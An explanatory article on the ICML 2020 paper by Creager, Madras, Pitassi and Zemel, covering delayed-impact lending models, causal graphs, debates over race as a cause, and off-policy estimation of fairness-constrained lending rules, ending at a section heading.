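# "Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems" by Creager, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (ICML 2020)

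## The 2018 lending model and its finding about delayed impact

*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2020) is a machine-learning paper by Elliot Creager, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel about automated decisions, such as loan approvals, that change the people who receive them. Creager et al. argue that modellers should represent such changes with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, so that other people can see the assumptions and alter them. They also argue that modellers can use the graph to simulate a new decision rule if they know the equations behind the arrows, and can still estimate the rule's effects from past data if they don't.

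Creager, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel posted a preprint in September 2019. In April 2020 they presented a short version, *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems: A Case Study in Lending*, at Causal Learning for Decision Making, a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations. That version covered only lending and put one of the three experiments, on a credit bureau, in an appendix. The full paper came out later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

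Lending is the main example because of an earlier result by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018). Most research on fairness in machine learning had judged a decision rule on a snapshot of the population at the moment of decision. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, they studied how a bank's fairness rule changes borrowers' credit scores once the borrowers have repaid or defaulted, which is the delayed impact of the title. They found that a rule meant to protect a group can lower that group's average score, in cases where a bank that cared only about profit would have raised it.

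### Three lending rules

The setting is a bank and two groups of applicants, one of which, the disadvantaged group, has lower credit scores on average. The bank always wants as much profit as it can get. What varies is the constraint on it:

- Under the maximum profit policy there is no constraint. The bank makes every loan it expects to earn money on, which comes to the same score cutoff for both groups.
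- Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate.
- Equal opportunity requires the same lending rate in both groups among the people who would repay. Applicants who would default do not count towards this rate.

In all three cases, the bank's best option is a threshold policy, which lends to everyone in a group whose score is above that group's cutoff. Liu and colleagues prove this under mild conditions, mainly that a higher score means a higher expected profit. If a higher score also means a better expected outcome for the borrower, then giving a fixed number of loans to a group's top scorers is also best for the group's average score. The analysis therefore needs only one number per group, the share of its members who get loans.

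### One round of lending

An applicant has a score x, and ρ(x) is the probability that someone with that score would repay a loan. In the theory ρ depends on the score alone, so two people with equal scores are equally good risks whichever group they belong to. If the bank lends, it makes a profit u₊ on repayment or takes a loss u₋ on default, and the borrower's score rises by c₊ or falls by c₋. The expected profit and the expected score change from one loan are then

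u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

where u₋ and c₋ are negative numbers. If the bank refuses, both quantities are zero. To get the average score change for a whole group, written Δμ, one multiplies Δ(x) by the share of the group that has score x and receives a loan, and adds up over all scores.

In one of their simulations, Liu and colleagues set the bank's profit on a repaid loan at 1 and its loss on a default at 4. The borrower's score rises by 75 after repayment and falls by 150 after default. The bank's expected profit is then u = 5ρ − 4, and the borrower's expected score change is Δ = 225ρ − 150. The bank breaks even at ρ = 0.8, and the expected score change is zero at ρ = 2/3.

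| Chance of repaying (ρ) | Bank's expected profit | Borrower's expected score change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −37.5 |

The middle row is where a fairness rule can do some good. A person with a 70% chance of repaying is a bad bet for the bank but comes out slightly ahead on average, and a bank left to itself turns that person away. Push the bank further, to people with even odds of repaying, and both sides lose. (These are averages, of course. Of ten borrowers in the top row, nine gain 75 points and one loses 150.)

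### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plot a group's average score change against the share of the group that gets loans, and call this the outcome curve. It starts at zero, where nobody borrows. The bank lends to the highest scorers first, and the curve rises until the next borrower has less than a two-thirds chance of repaying, then falls. Each new borrower adds no more to the average change than the one before, so the curve has a single hump.

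In an invented disadvantaged group, 20% of people have ρ = 0.9, 30% have ρ = 0.7 and 50% have ρ = 0.5. The maximum profit policy lends to the top 20% and raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. Lending to the middle 30% as well increases the gain to 12.75 points, its maximum. Each further loan lowers the average. The gain falls to zero when 84% of the group has loans, and lending to everyone lowers the group's average score by 6 points.

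Such a curve shows two kinds of harm. A policy causes active harm if the group's average score falls, which happens in this example when the bank lends to more than 84% of the group. It causes relative harm if the group does worse than it would have under the maximum profit policy, even if its average still rises. In the example, this happens when the bank lends to more than 56% of the group, and also when it lends too little, to less than 20%.

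The maximum profit policy cannot cause active harm if every loan with a positive expected profit also has a positive expected score change. This assumption holds with the constants above, since the bank lends only when the probability of repayment is at least 0.8, and a borrower's expected score change is positive above about 0.67. Every loan the bank chooses to make then raises its borrower's score on average, so the total expected change cannot be negative. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that a bank loses the sum it lent in a default but earns only interest on a repayment. That seems reasonable, but the c's are points on a credit bureau's scale and need not correspond to the bank's gains and losses. If a default lowered a score by 450 points instead of 150, the borrower's break-even probability would rise to about 0.86, above the bank's, and the policy would no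 longer be guaranteed to avoid active harm.

Fairness rules give no such guarantee, because they tie one group's lending rate to the other's. Under demographic parity, the bank raises the common rate as long as the extra profit from one group outweighs the extra losses from the other, so where it stops depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose 90% of the second group is at ρ = 0.9 and 10% at ρ = 0.5, and the disadvantaged group makes up 18% of the population. Once half of each group has loans, a further step gains the bank 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41 from the second group and loses it 0.18 × 1.5 = 0.27 on the disadvantaged one. The bank keeps going until it has lent to 90% of both groups, which is well into active harm. If the disadvantaged group makes up 30% of the population, the same step gains 0.35 and loses 0.45, so the bank stops at half, which happens to be the best point on the curve.

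The same sums for equal opportunity give a different switching point:

| Disadvantaged group's share of population | Demographic parity: lending rate, average score change | Equal opportunity: lending rate, average score change |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 90%, −2.25 | 93%, −3.2 |
| 22% | 90%, −2.25 | 50%, +12.75 |
| 30% | 50%, +12.75 | 50%, +12.75 |

The maximum profit policy gives +10.5 in every row. The numbers are made up, but Liu and colleagues prove the pattern in general. Demographic parity causes active harm when the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population and lending to it at the other group's maximum profit rate would lower its average score. Equal opportunity can cause active harm in much the same way. When the disadvantaged group is somewhat larger, either rule can beat the maximum profit policy.

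Neither fairness rule is safer in all cases, but Liu and colleagues give three conditions that together make equal opportunity the safer choice. The two groups' score distributions have the same shape, with the disadvantaged group's shifted down; the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score; and lending to everyone in the disadvantaged group who scores above its mean would raise the group's average score. When all three hold, equal opportunity raises that average wherever demographic parity does, and for some range of group sizes it raises the average while demographic parity lowers it.

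But equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This can happen when credit scores within that group are very unequal and most of its likely repayers are near the top of its range. The maximum profit policy may then already lend to a larger share of its likely repayers than of the other group's, even though it lends to a smaller share of the group overall. Equalizing the shares of repayers who get loans then means lending less to the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity never reduces lending to a group that starts with the lower lending rate.

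### The simulation on credit scores

To see where real populations fall, Liu and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They compared Black people, set at 18% of the population, with non-Hispanic white people, set at 82%. They counted a person as defaulting if that person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. The repayment curves in the data differ by race, so ρ here depends on the group as well as the score.

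When the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score, but equal opportunity did not. Equal opportunity gave them about the same expected change in score as the maximum profit policy, and its lending rate was much closer than demographic parity's to the rate that would have helped their scores most. When the loss was ten times the profit, neither fairness rule caused active harm. At that ratio, the bank breaks even only if the probability of repayment, ρ, is 10/11, or about 0.91, so it rejects a wide range of applicants whose scores would be expected to rise with a loan. A fairness rule can therefore make the bank lend considerably more before it reaches applicants whose scores would be expected to fall.

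The simulation uses real score distributions and default rates, but the score changes of 75 and 150 points and the two loss ratios are the authors' assumptions. The study did not observe how scores changed after a loan, and it used falling behind on any existing account as a proxy for failing to repay a new one. The conclusion about demographic parity reverses between a loss ratio of 4 and a ratio of 10. The simulation is therefore good evidence that one cannot assume a fairness rule helps, but weak evidence that demographic parity would hurt Black borrowers in any particular market.

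Liu and colleagues also consider a bank that underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores. Such a bank lends too little to that group under every rule. Its maximum profit policy is then lower on the rising side of the curve, so a fairness rule can help more before it leads to too much lending. The harmful cases are therefore less of a concern if credit scores understate how well a group would repay.

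Both fairness rules generally need a separate cutoff for each group, and Liu and colleagues note that such cutoffs may face legal challenges. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race in any aspect of a credit transaction (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026), so a cutoff set by race needs an exception to be lawful. The Bureau's 2026 final rule removed a likely exception. Lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for a special purpose credit program, which is for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule's effective date is July 21, 2026 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued over it on October 29,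 2026 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

### Limits of the model

The model covers one round of lending. Liu and colleagues say it could be run repeatedly, but they suspect that over longer periods the wider economy would matter more than the bank's choices. They track only the group's average, and leave the spread within the group and individual outcomes to later work.

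A refusal does no harm in the model. In practice, a rejected application can lower a credit score, though the authors consider the effect small next to that of a default. They show how to add a penalty for refusal. If each refusal lowered the score by 10 points, a loan would be better than a refusal for anyone with ρ above 0.62 instead of 0.67, which strengthens the case for lending more. In the invented group above, the maximum profit policy would then raise the average score by 2.5 points instead of 10.5, because it refuses 80% of the group.

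The strongest assumption is that the bank knows the outcome model, meaning ρ(x) and the score changes that follow from it. Liu and colleagues point out that a bank with this knowledge would not need either fairness rule. It could choose the lending rate that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score, within a limit on how much profit it is willing to give up. In the invented group, that means lending to the middle 30%, which reduces the bank's profit by 0.15 units per member of the group and raises the average gain from 10.5 to 12.75 points. But to find that rate, the bank has to know how people it has always turned away would have repaid, which its own loan records cannot show directly.

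## Fairness models redrawn as causal graphs

Liu and colleagues assume an outcome model in which scores affect who gets a loan and loans affect scores. Creager et al. rewrite it as a structural causal model, in which each of these causal claims is a separate equation that a reader can inspect or replace.

### How a structural causal model works

A structural causal model has two kinds of variables. Each variable of interest, such as a credit score or a loan decision, has an equation that computes it from its causes. The rest are random inputs, which represent everything the modeller leaves out. The equations are deterministic, so the random inputs fix the value of every other variable. In the graph, an arrow runs from a cause to each variable whose equation includes it.

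An ordinary statistical graph implies less than a structural causal model. If credit scores and repayment are correlated, a statistical graph can fit the data equally well with the arrow in either direction. A structural model with an arrow from score to repayment also implies that changing the score equation would change repayment, while changing the repayment equation would not change the current score.

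This matters when someone wants to know what a different decision would have led to. Take the invented disadvantaged group from the previous section, and let T = 1 mean getting a loan and Y = 1 mean repaying it. Under the maximum profit policy only the top 20% borrow, so the repayment rate among borrowers, E[Y | T = 1], is 0.9. If the bank lent to everyone, the rate would be the average over all three tiers of the group, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.64. The first rate is higher because the bank chose its borrowers by score, and people with higher scores repay more often. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop these models, writes the second rate as E[Y | do(T = 1)]. Computing it means deleting every arrow into T, setting T to 1 for everybody and rerunning the other equations.

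Few banks would lend to everyone, so the more useful operation is a policy intervention, written do(f_T → π). It replaces the decision equation f_T with a new rule π and leaves the other equations unchanged. The new rule can still depend on an applicant's score and group, so the arrows into T may stay.

### The lending model as equations

The redrawn lending model has six variables for each applicant. U_X and U_Y are random numbers between 0 and 1.

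| Variable | Equation | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Group | A = U_A | A random draw in proportion to the groups' sizes |
| Credit score | X = f_X(A, U_X) | The score at percentile U_X of the group's distribution |
| Loan | T = f_T(X, A, U_T) | 1 above the group's cutoff, 0 below it; U_T settles ties |
| Repayment | Y = f_Y(X, A, U_Y) | 1 if U_Y > 1 − ρ(X, A), otherwise 0 |
| Bank's profit | u = f_u(Y, T) | 0 without a loan; with one, u₊ on repayment or u₋ on default |
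| New score | X̃ = f_X̃(X, Y, T) | X without a loan; with one, X + c₊ or X + c₋ |

Y is a potential outcome that indicates whether an applicant would repay if given a loan. It has a value for every applicant, including those the bank refuses, so there is no arrow from T to Y. The bank's overall result is the average of u over all applicants, and the delayed impact on a group is the average of X̃ − X over its members. The three lending rules can then be compared by running three policy interventions on the same model, each with its own pair of cutoffs.

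An applicant with a score of 640, a 0.7 chance of repaying and a U_Y of 0.2 would default, because 0.2 is below 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. With a cutoff of 620, the bank makes the loan and loses 4 units, and the applicant's score falls by 150 points to 490. If the cutoff were 650 and the random inputs stayed the same, the bank would refuse the loan, its profit would be zero and the score would stay at 640. The stricter cutoff spares this applicant a 150-point drop, but it leaves people with a 0.7 chance of repaying 7.5 points worse off on average.

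Because the random inputs stay fixed, the comparison is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened to this same person. In *Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, a lecture on the same work, Zemel (2019) breaks the calculation into three steps: inferring the random inputs from what actually happened, changing the equation, and computing the new outcome.

Counterfactuals need stronger modelling assumptions than group averages do. Suppose a modeller wants to know whether the defaulter would have repaid with a higher score, one at which 80% of people repay. The default implies that U_Y was at most 0.3, and repayment at the higher score requires a U_Y above 0.2, so the chance of repayment is one in three. But the modeller could also give each score its own independent random input, which would make the chance 80%. Both versions produce the same repayment rate at every score and the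 same average result for every lending rule, so the modeller can't use loan records to choose between them.

### Feedback loops and departing users

To show that the method extends beyond lending, Creager et al. build a general model called the Fair-MDP. The name comes from the Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. In the Fair-MDP, a person's group A, which never changes, affects their starting feature X⁰. At each step k, a policy chooses a treatment Tᵏ from Xᵏ and A, and the next feature Xᵏ⁺¹ depends on Xᵏ, Tᵏ and A. Within any one group, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process.

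A feedback loop needs two more assumptions: the policy treats people above a cutoff, and treatment raises the feature while refusal lowers it. Suppose everyone in one group starts at 640 and everyone in the other at 600, the cutoff is 620, and each decision moves the feature by 10 points. After five rounds the groups are at 690 and 550, so the gap has grown from 40 to 140 even though both groups faced the same cutoff. The graph alone doesn't imply this, because the same arrows allow other outcomes. If refusal left the feature unchanged, as in the lending model, the lower group would stay at 600, and if treatment lowered the feature, the gap would shrink.

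The second example starts from *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* by Hashimoto and colleagues (2018). A company repeatedly retrains a classifier, such as a speech recognizer, on its current users. The users belong to groups the company can't observe. Each group's data stay the same over time, but users are more likely to leave if the classifier works badly for them, so a badly served group shrinks and has less influence on the next round of training. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification.

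Overall accuracy can rise while this happens. Suppose one group has 80 users and an error rate of 5%, and another has 20 users and an error rate of 30%. The overall error rate is 10%. If everyone the classifier got wrong leaves and nobody joins, 76 and 14 users remain. If each group's error rate stays the same, the overall rate drops to 8.9%, and a company that tracked only the overall rate would think the product was improving. Hashimoto and colleagues propose training for the worst case, keeping errors low for any possible group above a minimum size. In practice, this gives more weight to the examples with the highest errors.

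In the causal version, a modeller can replace the equation for how groups grow and shrink, or set the number of new users who join each group. Creager et al. suggest these interventions but run no experiments on this model. Their appendix also contains graphs of a hiring market, a news recommender and a lending model in which decisions change whole populations rather than the individuals who receive them.

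### Three arguments for graphs

Creager et al. give three reasons for using graphs: visualization, introspection and evaluation. Visualization means that a graph can convey a model's basic assumptions to people who don't read equations, such as regulators. This is plausible for the lending model, but the news recommender needs about two dozen symbols, and the hiring market needs two graphs at different levels of detail. Zemel lists tangled graphs as a limitation and says that non-experts need the right level of abstraction. Creager et al. did not test the graphs on such readers. A graph also omits the size of each effect. The arrow from repayment to new score looks the same whether a default lowers the score by 150 points or 450, and that difference determines whether the maximum profit policy is sure to avoid active harm.

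The case for causal graphs as an aid to introspection is that drawing one forces modellers to make their assumptions explicit, so that others can challenge them. Creager et al. found some direct evidence for this when they redrew Liu and colleagues' lending model. They had to decide whether to put an arrow from group to repayment, and noticed that Liu and colleagues' theory implies no arrow while their code implies one. The arrow matters because, if two groups repay at different rates at the same score, the bank breaks even at a different score for each group, and a single cutoff no longer maximizes its profit.

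Liu and colleagues do disclose this change in their simulation section, where they call it a relaxation of the model. They add that the scores may measure the two groups differently, in which case corrected scores would restore a single curve. A careful reader of the original could therefore have found the discrepancy without the graph, but the graph makes it hard to miss, which is a smaller but real benefit. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) say in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that causal language can also make the value judgments in a fairness problem more explicit.

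Evaluation covers both simulation and estimation. For simulation, the graph is mainly a convenience. It lets one change a single equation and rerun the rest, but Liu and colleagues computed their results without one. The graph matters more for estimation, which depends on the arrows that are missing. In the lending graph, only score and group affect both the loan decision and repayment. If that is true, an analyst can use past borrowers to estimate how refused applicants with the same score and group would have repaid. But if loan officers also considered job security, and the records omit it, the estimate will be wrong and the analyst won't be able to detect the error from the data.

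In his lecture, Zemel lists unobserved common causes as a special concern and notes that causal assumptions are often untestable, especially in fairness problems, so everything depends on having the right expert. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Causal Humility* (2026), on how much authority fairness claims deserve under causal uncertainty, cites two papers from the same year on what to do when the causal graph is imperfect or uncertain.

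### Race as a cause

In the lending simulations the groups are racial groups, so the arrow from group to score makes race a cause of credit scores. Several scholars had already objected to treating race this way. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that race is a status that society ascribes to people, based partly on their appearance, class and ancestry. Their diagram therefore has arrows into race, whereas in the lending graph race comes from a random draw. They also cite disputed evidence that people's recorded race can change after they receive welfare or go to prison. If so, money troubles can affect recorded race, an effect the lending graph leaves out.

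Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) collect further objections in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*. One is that race shapes so much of a person's life that it makes no sense to imagine two people who are identical except for race. Another is that analysts who treat race, rather than racial stratification, as the root cause of a disparity may recommend policies that don't work. The lending graph is open to this second criticism because its single arrow from race to score combines inherited wealth, segregation and everything else behind the gap in scores. The model therefore can't be used to compare a change in any of these with a change in the bank's cutoffs.

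The most fundamental objection is to modularity, the assumption that one equation can change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption fails for categories like sex and race because many of their supposed effects are part of what the categories are. They use Catholicism as an example. Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope are part of what makes it Catholicism, rather than effects of it, so it is confused to ask what effect being Catholic would have without them. Similarly, they argue, one can't remove the social patterns attached to a sex and then measure the effect of what remains. They still agree that modellers should state their assumptions openly, and propose diagrams of what constitutes a category.

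Creager et al. answer in a footnote that they aim to show what causal modelling can do, not to decide whether this model suits lending. They write that the arrow from race to score is consistent with the original paper and captures the statistics of the data, but is open to the criticisms made by Benthall and Haynes and by Hanna and colleagues.

The first half of that defence is doubtful. Liu and colleagues gave each group its own distribution of scores, a statistical description that implies nothing about why the distributions differ. They present it as an advantage that their model avoids "the delicate modeling step involving the sensitive attribute" and needs only the mechanism from decisions to outcomes. The causal arrow is therefore Creager et al.'s addition.

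The arrow from race to credit score matters little when comparing lending policies. If one deletes it and instead makes family history a cause of both recorded race and credit score, with the same distribution of scores in each group, every lending rule has exactly the same effect on profits and scores as before. A policy intervention changes the bank's equation and never sets anyone's race, so the average score change for a group describes the people recorded as its members and is not an effect of race. The objections would matter if someone used the graph to compute how a Black applicant would have fared as a white one. The modularity objection also has some force over longer periods, since decades of different lending could change how group membership relates to a person's finances, and so change the equations that the model holds fixed.

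Some fairness definitions do depend on changing a person's group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed the definition of that name, which requires a prediction about a person to be the same as it would have been had they belonged to another group. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan and colleagues, 2022) proved that for policies satisfying several definitions of this general kind, there is almost always an available alternative that everyone with preferences in a broad class would favor. In college admissions, for example, this includes anyone who values both academic preparation and diversity. The result doesn't directly affect Creager et al., who propose no definition of fairness. They examine two statistical rules, demographic parity and equal opportunity, and use the graph to predict what these rules would do. Nilforoshan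 and colleagues also judge rules by their results.

Whether race can be a cause is still disputed. Kusner and colleagues defend the view that it can by pointing to experiments that randomize the names on job applications, which change one aspect of race, how employers perceive it. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, this focus on perception is now the predominant view in causal inference; they question whether it settles the matter. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, holds that discrimination is partly a causal concept and offers a causal analysis meant to be compatible with race being socially constructed. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reviews another option, treating race as a "bundle of sticks" and studying the parts that someone could change,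 such as education. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) examines whether an effect of race must hold all else equal. On the constructivist accounts it considers, a person's actual or presumed descent can stay fixed while their neighbourhood or criminal record varies.

### Other ways to write the same models

A Markov decision process with group and score together as the state could also represent the lending model, and would give the same results. The graph in Creager et al. shows more detail within the state. In the lending graph, for instance, group affects the new score only through the old score, the loan decision and repayment. A single transition rule from one state to the next need not show this, and knowing it helps when estimating effects from data.

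D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Is Not Static*, also simulate the long-term results of fairness rules, but they build their simulations from agents, which make decisions, and environments, which respond. Creager et al. describe the two approaches as complementary. Agents and environments are a natural way to organize a simulation, while a causal graph can describe what happens inside the environment and guide estimation when its equations are unknown.

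The closest rival to Pearl's causal graphs is Donald Rubin's potential outcomes framework, which defines a causal effect by comparing what would happen to the same person under different treatments. Weinberger (2022), in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, argues that the two differ because of practical modelling choices, not because they define causation differently. Some researchers combine them. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) describes a recent use of single-world intervention graphs, which put potential outcomes into a causal graph, to study whether test questions are fair. Creager et al. mention these graphs as an alternative, and their own graph also mixes the frameworks, since its repayment variable is a potential outcome.

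## Estimating an untried lending policy from past loans

Suppose a bank with years of records from a maximum profit policy wants to predict how switching to equal opportunity would affect its profit and borrowers' scores. It could try the new rule on a random sample of applicants, but Creager et al. consider such trials often unethical or unsafe. It can't simulate the new rule either, because it doesn't know all the equations a simulation would need. That leaves off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of a new policy from data collected under an old one.

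The bank already has most of the data it needs. Applications show each group's distribution of scores, and accounts show how much the bank earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default. The repayment equation is harder to estimate because whether an applicant would repay is a potential outcome, which the bank sees only for people it lent to. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. An equal opportunity rule will usually lower the disadvantaged group's cutoff, so the bank has the fewest repayment records for the people it would newly lend to.

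### When borrowers can stand in for refused applicants

The bank chose borrowers for their high scores, so their outcomes as a whole don't reliably predict those of refused applicants. But a borrower and a refused applicant from the same group with the same score may be comparable. An analyst can use the backdoor criterion to check whether such a comparison is sound. A backdoor path connects the decision to the outcome and begins with an arrow pointing into the decision. A set of variables satisfies the criterion if it blocks every backdoor path and includes nothing that the decision affects.

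In the lending graph, one backdoor path runs from the loan decision back to the credit score, then forward through repayment to the bank's profit. The others go through group. Holding score and group fixed blocks them all, and the loan affects neither an applicant's group nor the score they applied with. Among applicants who share both, only chance separates those who got loans from those who didn't, so the borrowers' repayment rate applies to everyone. The bank's expected profit per applicant under a new policy π is then

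the average over all applicants of π(X, A) × E[u | T = 1, X, A]

where X is the score, A is the group, and π(X, A) is 1 if the new policy would lend to the applicant and 0 if it wouldn't. The last factor is the average profit u on past loans (T = 1) to people with that score and group.

This needs two more assumptions, overlap and consistency. Overlap means that applicants at every score in each group had some chance of getting a loan and some chance of being refused. Consistency means that a borrower's recorded repayment matches the potential outcome in the model. Consistency could fail if the new loans came with different terms. Creager et al. acknowledge that both assumptions can be hard to verify from past data.

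The workshop version described repayment as "missing-not-at-random", meaning that whether it is missing depends on its value, even after accounting for all recorded data. The graph implies no such dependence, because score and group account for the whole link between lending and repayment. The ICML version dropped the term.

### Regression and the doubly robust estimator

For the regression estimator, the analyst uses past borrowers to fit a curve, f_Reg(X, A), that predicts profit from score and group. The estimate is the curve's average over the applicants whom the new policy would lend to:

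E_Reg(π) = E[f_Reg(X, A) | π(X, A) = 1]

The alternative is the doubly robust estimator, which combines the same curve with a reweighting of the records:

E_DR(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [Cᵢuᵢ/pᵢ − ((Cᵢ − pᵢ)/pᵢ) × f_Reg(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)]

The sum covers all n applicants. Cᵢ is 1 if the bank's past decision on applicant i agrees with what π would decide, and 0 otherwise. pᵢ is the probability of that agreement given the applicant's score and group, and uᵢ is the recorded profit. The first term does the reweighting, so if one in ten similar applicants got a loan, each of those borrowers counts ten times. The second term uses the regression to correct for chance imbalances in who got loans. If π would refuse an applicant, the profit is zero and the prediction should be zero too, so that applicant adds nothing to the sum.

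In a hypothetical group of 100 low-score applicants, each has a 50% chance of repaying. The old policy lent to 10 of them at random and refused the other 90. Of the 10, 5 repaid and 5 defaulted. The new policy would lend to all 100. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4, the true expected profit is −1.5 per applicant. A regression that extrapolates from high scorers might predict −0.5, which would be correct if these applicants had a 70% chance of repaying.

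The 10 loans lost the bank 15 units in total. The doubly robust formula divides this by 0.1, which gives a loss of 150 units, or 1.5 per applicant. In the second term, each borrower contributes (1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 9 times the prediction and each refused applicant contributes −1 times the prediction. With 10 borrowers and 90 refusals, the contributions cancel, so the estimate is −1.5 per applicant whatever the regression predicts.

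An accurate regression can also rescue a wrong probability. If the analyst believes that 20% of these applicants had a chance of a loan when the true figure is 10%, the estimate is still right as long as the regression is:

| Assumed chance of a loan | Regression predicts −1.5 (right) | Regression predicts −0.5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (right) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.2 (wrong) | −1.5 | −1.0 |

The regression also reduces noise. Suppose chance had produced 12 loans instead of 10, with 6 repaid. Reweighting alone would then give −1.8, while the doubly robust formula would give −1.7 with the bad regression and −1.5 with the accurate one.

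### The experiment

Creager et al. compared the two estimators on data simulated from the lending model. They could check each estimate against the truth because the simulator generates a repayment outcome for every applicant, including those the bank refuses. They made 13 data sets of 10,000 applicants each, fitted the models separately on 11 to get confidence intervals, and kept one for choosing policies and one for the final test.

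In the simulated past, the bank uses a cutoff of 620 for both groups. Creager et al. call this the maximum profit policy, but it can only approximate one because the groups' repayment curves differ. A strict cutoff would violate overlap, because nobody below 620 would have a loan, so they flip each decision with probability 0.1. They model both repayment and the bank's past decisions with regularized logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve and penalizes large coefficients.

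Creager et al. first estimated the bank's profit at cutoffs from 300 to 850, in steps of 5. The doubly robust estimator had the lower error in both groups across the range, and the regression was least accurate at low cutoffs, which they attribute to the shortage of low-score borrowers in the old data. They plotted the errors but did not tabulate them. The axes in the workshop version run to about 0.5 for one group and 0.25 for the other, on a scale where a repaid loan earns 1. Estimates of the score change followed a similar pattern.

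The second test was whether better estimates lead to better policies. The goal was to maximize

V = U − λδ

where U is the bank's average profit per applicant, δ is the equal opportunity gap, and λ sets how much the gap counts. The gap is the difference between the groups' lending rates among people who would repay. For each λ from 0 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, Creager et al. tried every pair of group cutoffs, picked the pair with the highest estimated V, and used the simulator to find its true value.

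Estimating δ is awkward because the bank doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid. Bayes' rule rewrites the lending rate among repayers as

(lending rate × repayment rate among borrowers) / repayment rate if everyone borrowed

The new policy's lending rate is easy to find, and either estimator can supply the repayment rate among its borrowers. To get the denominator, which is the whole population's repayment rate, Creager et al. imagined policies that lend at random, whose borrowers would repay at that same rate. They estimated the repayment rate under ten such policies and averaged the results.

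The estimated gap depends partly on people whom the new policy would also refuse, because the denominator includes everyone who would repay. In the invented disadvantaged group from the first section, 20% of people have a repayment probability of 0.9, 30% have 0.7 and 50% have 0.5. A policy that lends to the top half reaches 0.39/0.64, or 61%, of those who would repay. If a regression estimated the refused half's repayment probability at 0.7 instead of 0.5, that figure would fall to 0.39/0.74, or 53%. The bank would then overestimate the gap and might lower the cutoff too far.

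The doubly robust estimator led to policies with higher true values of V. The advantage must be less than about 0.18 units of profit per applicant, because the workshop plot's scale runs from about 0.25 to 0.425. Creager et al. stress that this improvement requires assumptions about which arrows are in the graph but not exact knowledge of the equations.

### Regression makes the same causal assumption

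Creager et al. describe the regression as a natural baseline "in the absence of causal reasoning", and conclude that causal reasoning improves off-policy evaluation. That conclusion is too strong, because a well-fitted regression on score and group also estimates the causal quantity correctly if score and group satisfy the backdoor criterion. Their abstract in the ICML proceedings calls the approach "estimation by adjustment", and regression is a form of adjustment. *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (2024) lists regression, reweighting and the doubly robust method as the three standard ways to estimate a policy's value.

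The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the same assumption. Regression may have done worse because its S-shaped curve was fitted mostly to high scorers and matched low scorers poorly. A more flexible curve, or one that gave low-score borrowers more weight, might have closed much of the gap. Creager et al. don't report results for either. They also don't report results for reweighting alone, which would have shown how much the combination adds.

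The graph also did not change which variables the analyst used. Score and group are the only variables recorded before the decision, so an analyst without a causal graph would probably have adjusted for both. A harder test would have included a tempting variable that the backdoor criterion rules out, such as the borrower's new score, which rises after repayment and falls after default. A regression that included the new score would predict past profits almost perfectly but be useless for new applicants, who don't have one yet.

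The doubly robust estimator's guarantee may not apply here either. In the simulated records, the chance of a loan jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at the cutoff. A logistic curve in the score can't reproduce that jump, so the estimated probabilities were probably wrong at many scores. The guarantee then depends on the repayment curve being right. The lower error is real, but it is a finding from this simulation and doesn't follow from the theory.

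The printed regression formula also averages only over people who would get loans, while the doubly robust formula averages over all applicants. If a policy lends to 20% of applicants at an expected profit of 0.5 each, the first average is 0.5 and the second is 0.1. The difference is probably just loose notation. If the actual calculations had differed this way, the regression's errors would have been largest at high cutoffs, where few people get loans. They were largest at low cutoffs, where nearly everyone gets a loan and the two averages are almost equal.

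### Banks that do not lend at random

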